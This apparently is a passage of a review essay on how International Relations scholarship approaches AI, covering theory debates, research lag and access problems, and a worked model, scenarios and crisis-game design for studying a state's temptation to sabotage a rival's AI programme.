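Bode finds that strategists have mostly added AI to theories they already had. Some treat technology as a neutral tool, while others treat it as a force with its own momentum, to which states can only adapt. More recently, researchers have assumed that politics and society shape a technology as it develops. If people set the pace of AI, researchers studying transition risks have to explain why people chose that pace as well as how it affects the world. Other researchers have recently questioned whether an AI arms race is inevitable,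 or have studied technology companies and countries in the Global South, which scholars of great powers tend to neglect.

The introduction to *AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a forum that takes stock of the field, concludes that AI has so far widened existing gaps and rivalries more than it has overturned anything. In one essay, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen warn that the field could repeat the mistakes it made in studying cyber conflict. Early research concentrated on attacks against computer networks, and few experts recognised the threat from online information campaigns until after Russia's campaign against American politics in 2014–16. Many scholars also assumed that nobody could identify a cyberattacker, but this turned out to be possible fairly often, given time and money. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen therefore want less study of the machines and more of the institutions that adopt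 them.

### Do IR scholars need new theories?

In November 2023, the British defence institute RUSI asked ten IR scholars to place themselves on a line between "no new framework needed" and "new framework needed". Their positions varied widely, Hüsch reports in *RUSI Disruptive Technologies Workshop Report*. Those who wanted new theory argued that AI takes over thinking as well as physical work, and that theories about states overlook the companies that build it. Others replied that existing ideas, such as the lag between a technology and the rules for it, already cover much of this. Several doubted that any single theory could explain AI's effects. One said that IR had a "technology problem" because scholars often mentioned technology without developing a concept of it.

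Five scholars continued the argument in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI* (Payne, Watts and colleagues, 2024), published in the RUSI Journal. One of them, Burton, defends the old theories in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*. The security dilemma can explain why one state's military AI frightens another, and theories about institutions can explain why both might still agree to rules. He thinks scholars should refine these ideas for AI. In *Do We Really Need International Relations Theories to Plan for AI?*, Amuso, another of the five, questions whether planners need IR theory at all.

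In a commentary for RUSI, Kenneth Payne argues for new thinking. He calls AI a decision-making technology and says that for the first time a non-human intelligence will shape human destiny. He also complains that the most cynical pundits change their criteria whenever AI improves, or won't take the time to read about it.

Some scholars are more worried about where the field gets its information. Participants in the RUSI workshop asked who circulates claims about AI's long-term risks and what they are trying to sell. Burton argues that talk of existential threat serves political and commercial purposes, including raising money for military AI. Bode points out that governments often invite company representatives to advise them as experts, which favors corporate expertise over other kinds.

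Payne and Burton may disagree less than it seems. The bargaining model of war needs no revision while human leaders make the decisions, even if AI causes the shift in power. It might need revision if both governments took advice from systems trained on much the same text, because they could then make the same mistake in the same crisis. Researchers could test for such shared errors in crisis games, since a new theory is most useful when it predicts something the old ones don't.

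### Why the research is hard to do

Academic publishing is slower than AI development. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) searched 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested language models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of the test. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about nine months of progress, not counting the wait for publication. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the newest model in a study was on average about a year and a half old by mid-2026.

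These figures come mostly from tests of models, and much IR research stays useful for longer. Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war still applies because it doesn't depend on what any particular weapon can do. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating claims about the past from claims about current AI, and updating only the second kind. Scholars could also name the exact model and settings they used. Only 21.2 per cent of the full articles on reasoning models that Gringras examined reported whether reasoning was switched on.

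Survey results can come out much faster than journal articles. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Snap Poll 24 Report*, asked American IR scholars about the Iran war and published the results in March 2026. A similar poll could ask scholars every year which AI crises they expect, so that others could later check those predictions against what happened.

Scholars also lack data that companies and security services have, such as what unreleased models can do and what rival governments are probably planning. Gringras wants research funders to provide access to models, which would help with testing but would not open company records. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could include a social scientist to record how a company behaves when a competitor pulls ahead. Officials' beliefs are easier to study. *What 111 National Security Practitioners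 and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology about what AI can do and how respondents weigh its risks against the pressure to deploy it.

Universities give scholars little reason to take on this work. Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney found in a survey of IR scholars that tenure decisions undervalue policy-relevant publications. This is only indirect evidence about research on events that haven't happened, but a scholar who spends three years on a crisis that never comes may have even less to show a tenure committee. Journals could help by accepting a forecast or a game based on its design, before anyone knows the result. Finding an audience seems less of a problem, since *International Relations Scholars, the Media, and the Dilemma of Consensus* (2025) cites growing evidence that scholars get their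 ideas into the press.

Few scholars know both AI and international politics. Burton gives the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. Computer scientists have written extensively about the technique, but there is almost no work on its political causes and consequences. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says he can't judge how likely AGI is to arrive soon, and analyses what would follow if it did. That is a sensible division of labour, as long as someone else estimates the likelihood.

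Experience with AI also varies by age and rank. In a survey of Middle East scholars by Jones, Lynch and Telhami, 76 per cent of graduate students used AI, compared with 26 per cent of emeritus professors. Using a chatbot doesn't make anyone an expert, but senior scholars often decide what journals publish and whom departments hire. Drezner wonders whether AI could help theorists understand very complex systems, though he admits it might be "a gateway to an awful lot of bad theorizing".

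Several programmes are trying to bring the two fields together. The volume by Kreps and colleagues came from a joint project of RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, which commissioned essays from specialists in AI, international relations and national security. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* describes a two-day conference that Perry World House held for such specialists in October 2025. In May 2026, a task force of the American Political Science Association released the introduction to its report, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, which covers national security and international relations. Bridging the Gap, a programme that links scholars with policymakers, has organised a workshop with the director of New America's Future Security Scenarios Lab. These projects help with the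 shortage of expertise but do less about access to company data or tenure rules, which universities, companies and governments would have to change.

### One danger from start to finish

Suppose a state is tempted to sabotage a rival's AI programme because it fears the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Researchers could study this danger with each of the methods described so far, starting with a precise account of how it arises.

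Let q be the trailing state's estimate of the chance that its rival will soon gain such a lead, which would cost the trailing state L. Sabotage would prevent the lead with probability s. With probability e, it would also start a war that costs W, whether or not the fear was justified. Sabotage is better than doing nothing if

qsL > eW.

If L and W are both 100, s is 0.5 and e is 0.2, the state gains from sabotage when q is above 0.4. If q is 0.5, sabotage now is worth 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5. But if the state could wait six months, learn whether the lead was real, and still have the same chance of success, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (50 − 20) = 15.

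Now suppose the rival is moving its AI to dispersed sites, which will cut the chance of successful sabotage to 0.25. Waiting is then worth only 0.5 × (25 − 20) = 2.5, so the trailing state does better by attacking at once. Dispersal could therefore bring forward the attack it was meant to prevent, even though it looks purely defensive.

Without the model, researchers might overlook the timing of defensive measures. But they can't get the numbers from it or use it to show that leaders think this way.

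The next step is to write two scenarios that both begin in 2028, when an American company finishes a system that does most of its own research. In "Open lead", the company describes the system publicly and lets foreign experts test it. Chinese officials conclude that the United States will need years to turn it into military power, and they concentrate on catching up. In "Dark lead", the company stops publishing. Chinese officials learn that the company will move the system from a data centre in a Gulf state to secret sites within a month. They can't tell what it can do, and someone disables the data centre's cooling. The Gulf government, which had taken no side in the race, must decide whether to name the attacker.

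The scenarios turn the model's symbols into observable events and add a third country that the model left out, but they can't show which future is more likely. Researchers should also write a pair of scenarios in which China leads, because American officials might react differently from Chinese ones.

A crisis game can then test whether the closing window makes players more likely to choose sabotage. Every team plays the leaders of the trailing state and receives the same intelligence about the rival's AI. Half the teams also hear that the rival will finish dispersing its systems in 30 days, while the rest hear that it has no plans to move them. If 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would choose sabotage, researchers need about 39 teams per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four people per team, that is about 310 players, far fewer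 than the 580 in the game about hacking nuclear command systems. The game would not show how often a real government would attack.

Three indicators could show which scenario the world was moving towards.

| Indicator | What it tells us about the model | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the trailing state's military and policy journals that expect a rival to gain a decisive AI lead soon | Whether q is rising | The government may censor articles or plant them |
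| A leading developer starts moving its models to undisclosed sites | Whether s is about to fall | Companies also move for commercial reasons |
| Attempts to break into the control systems of AI data centres and their power supplies | Whether someone is preparing sabotage | Criminals may do the same to demand a ransom |

Area specialists already know how to read such journals, so the first indicator suits their skills. But none of the three indicators has a track record, so researchers can't yet say what share of the alarms would be false.

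A trigger could combine the first two. Suppose researchers read a fresh sample of 200 articles each quarter and about a fifth express the fear. Chance alone could easily move that share by 8 percentage points between quarters, so a rise of 10 points would be a reasonable threshold. If the share rose that much while a developer was planning to move its models, the leading state's government would have two weeks to review the move and decide what to tell its rival. Officials would then review the move before it was complete, though the rival might still not believe their explanation.

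Before running the game, the researchers should publish a dated statement of what would show they were wrong. Finding no difference between the two groups would count only weakly against the mechanism, because with 39 teams of each kind, the estimated difference could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 175 teams of each kind. The researchers could also test whether attempts to break into data centres become more common shortly before developers disperse their models. If developers made several such moves over five years and attempts never rose beforehand, a closing window would probably matter less than the model implies. This test depends on companies reporting the attempts, since governments rarely admit to sabotage.

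The trailing state might also keep stealing models without damaging anything, even while writers in its journals warned of a decisive American lead. That would support Karl Mueller's suggestion that China may prefer to copy American discoveries, and the researchers would have to revise their account of what the trailing state wants.

### Could the research make the danger worse?

Scholars who study imagined dangers may make them seem more real. Bode describes research on how the idea of an AI arms race could increase tension between great powers and hide opportunities to cooperate. If scholars can influence officials through the press, they can also spread a mistaken fear. A general might read the worked example, for instance, and conclude that the time to attack was running out.

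Some scholars openly take a side. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, proposes a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI. Hüsch, whose report is much more measured, also hopes that better understanding will help countries such as Britain gain a strategic advantage. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that research like this serves Western strategy.

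Governments will act on assumptions about their rivals whether or not scholars publish any, and hidden assumptions are harder to correct. In the late 1950s, American officials secretly estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", but outsiders could not properly check the reasoning behind the estimates. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number at 10 to 25.

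Anyone who doubts the worked example can change its numbers. If the chance that sabotage starts a war is 0.3 instead of 0.2, attacking now has an expected value of −5, and the state should hold back. Readers can't do this with a secret memo that contains only the claim that the rival must be stopped.

Even when scholars publish their assumptions, their choice of subject isn't neutral. They should say who paid for the work and invite colleagues from the rival state, and from countries caught between the two sides, to write their own versions of the scenarios. They should publish the results even if players show little interest in sabotage. They can leave out details that would mainly help an attacker, such as which parts of a data centre are easiest to disable.
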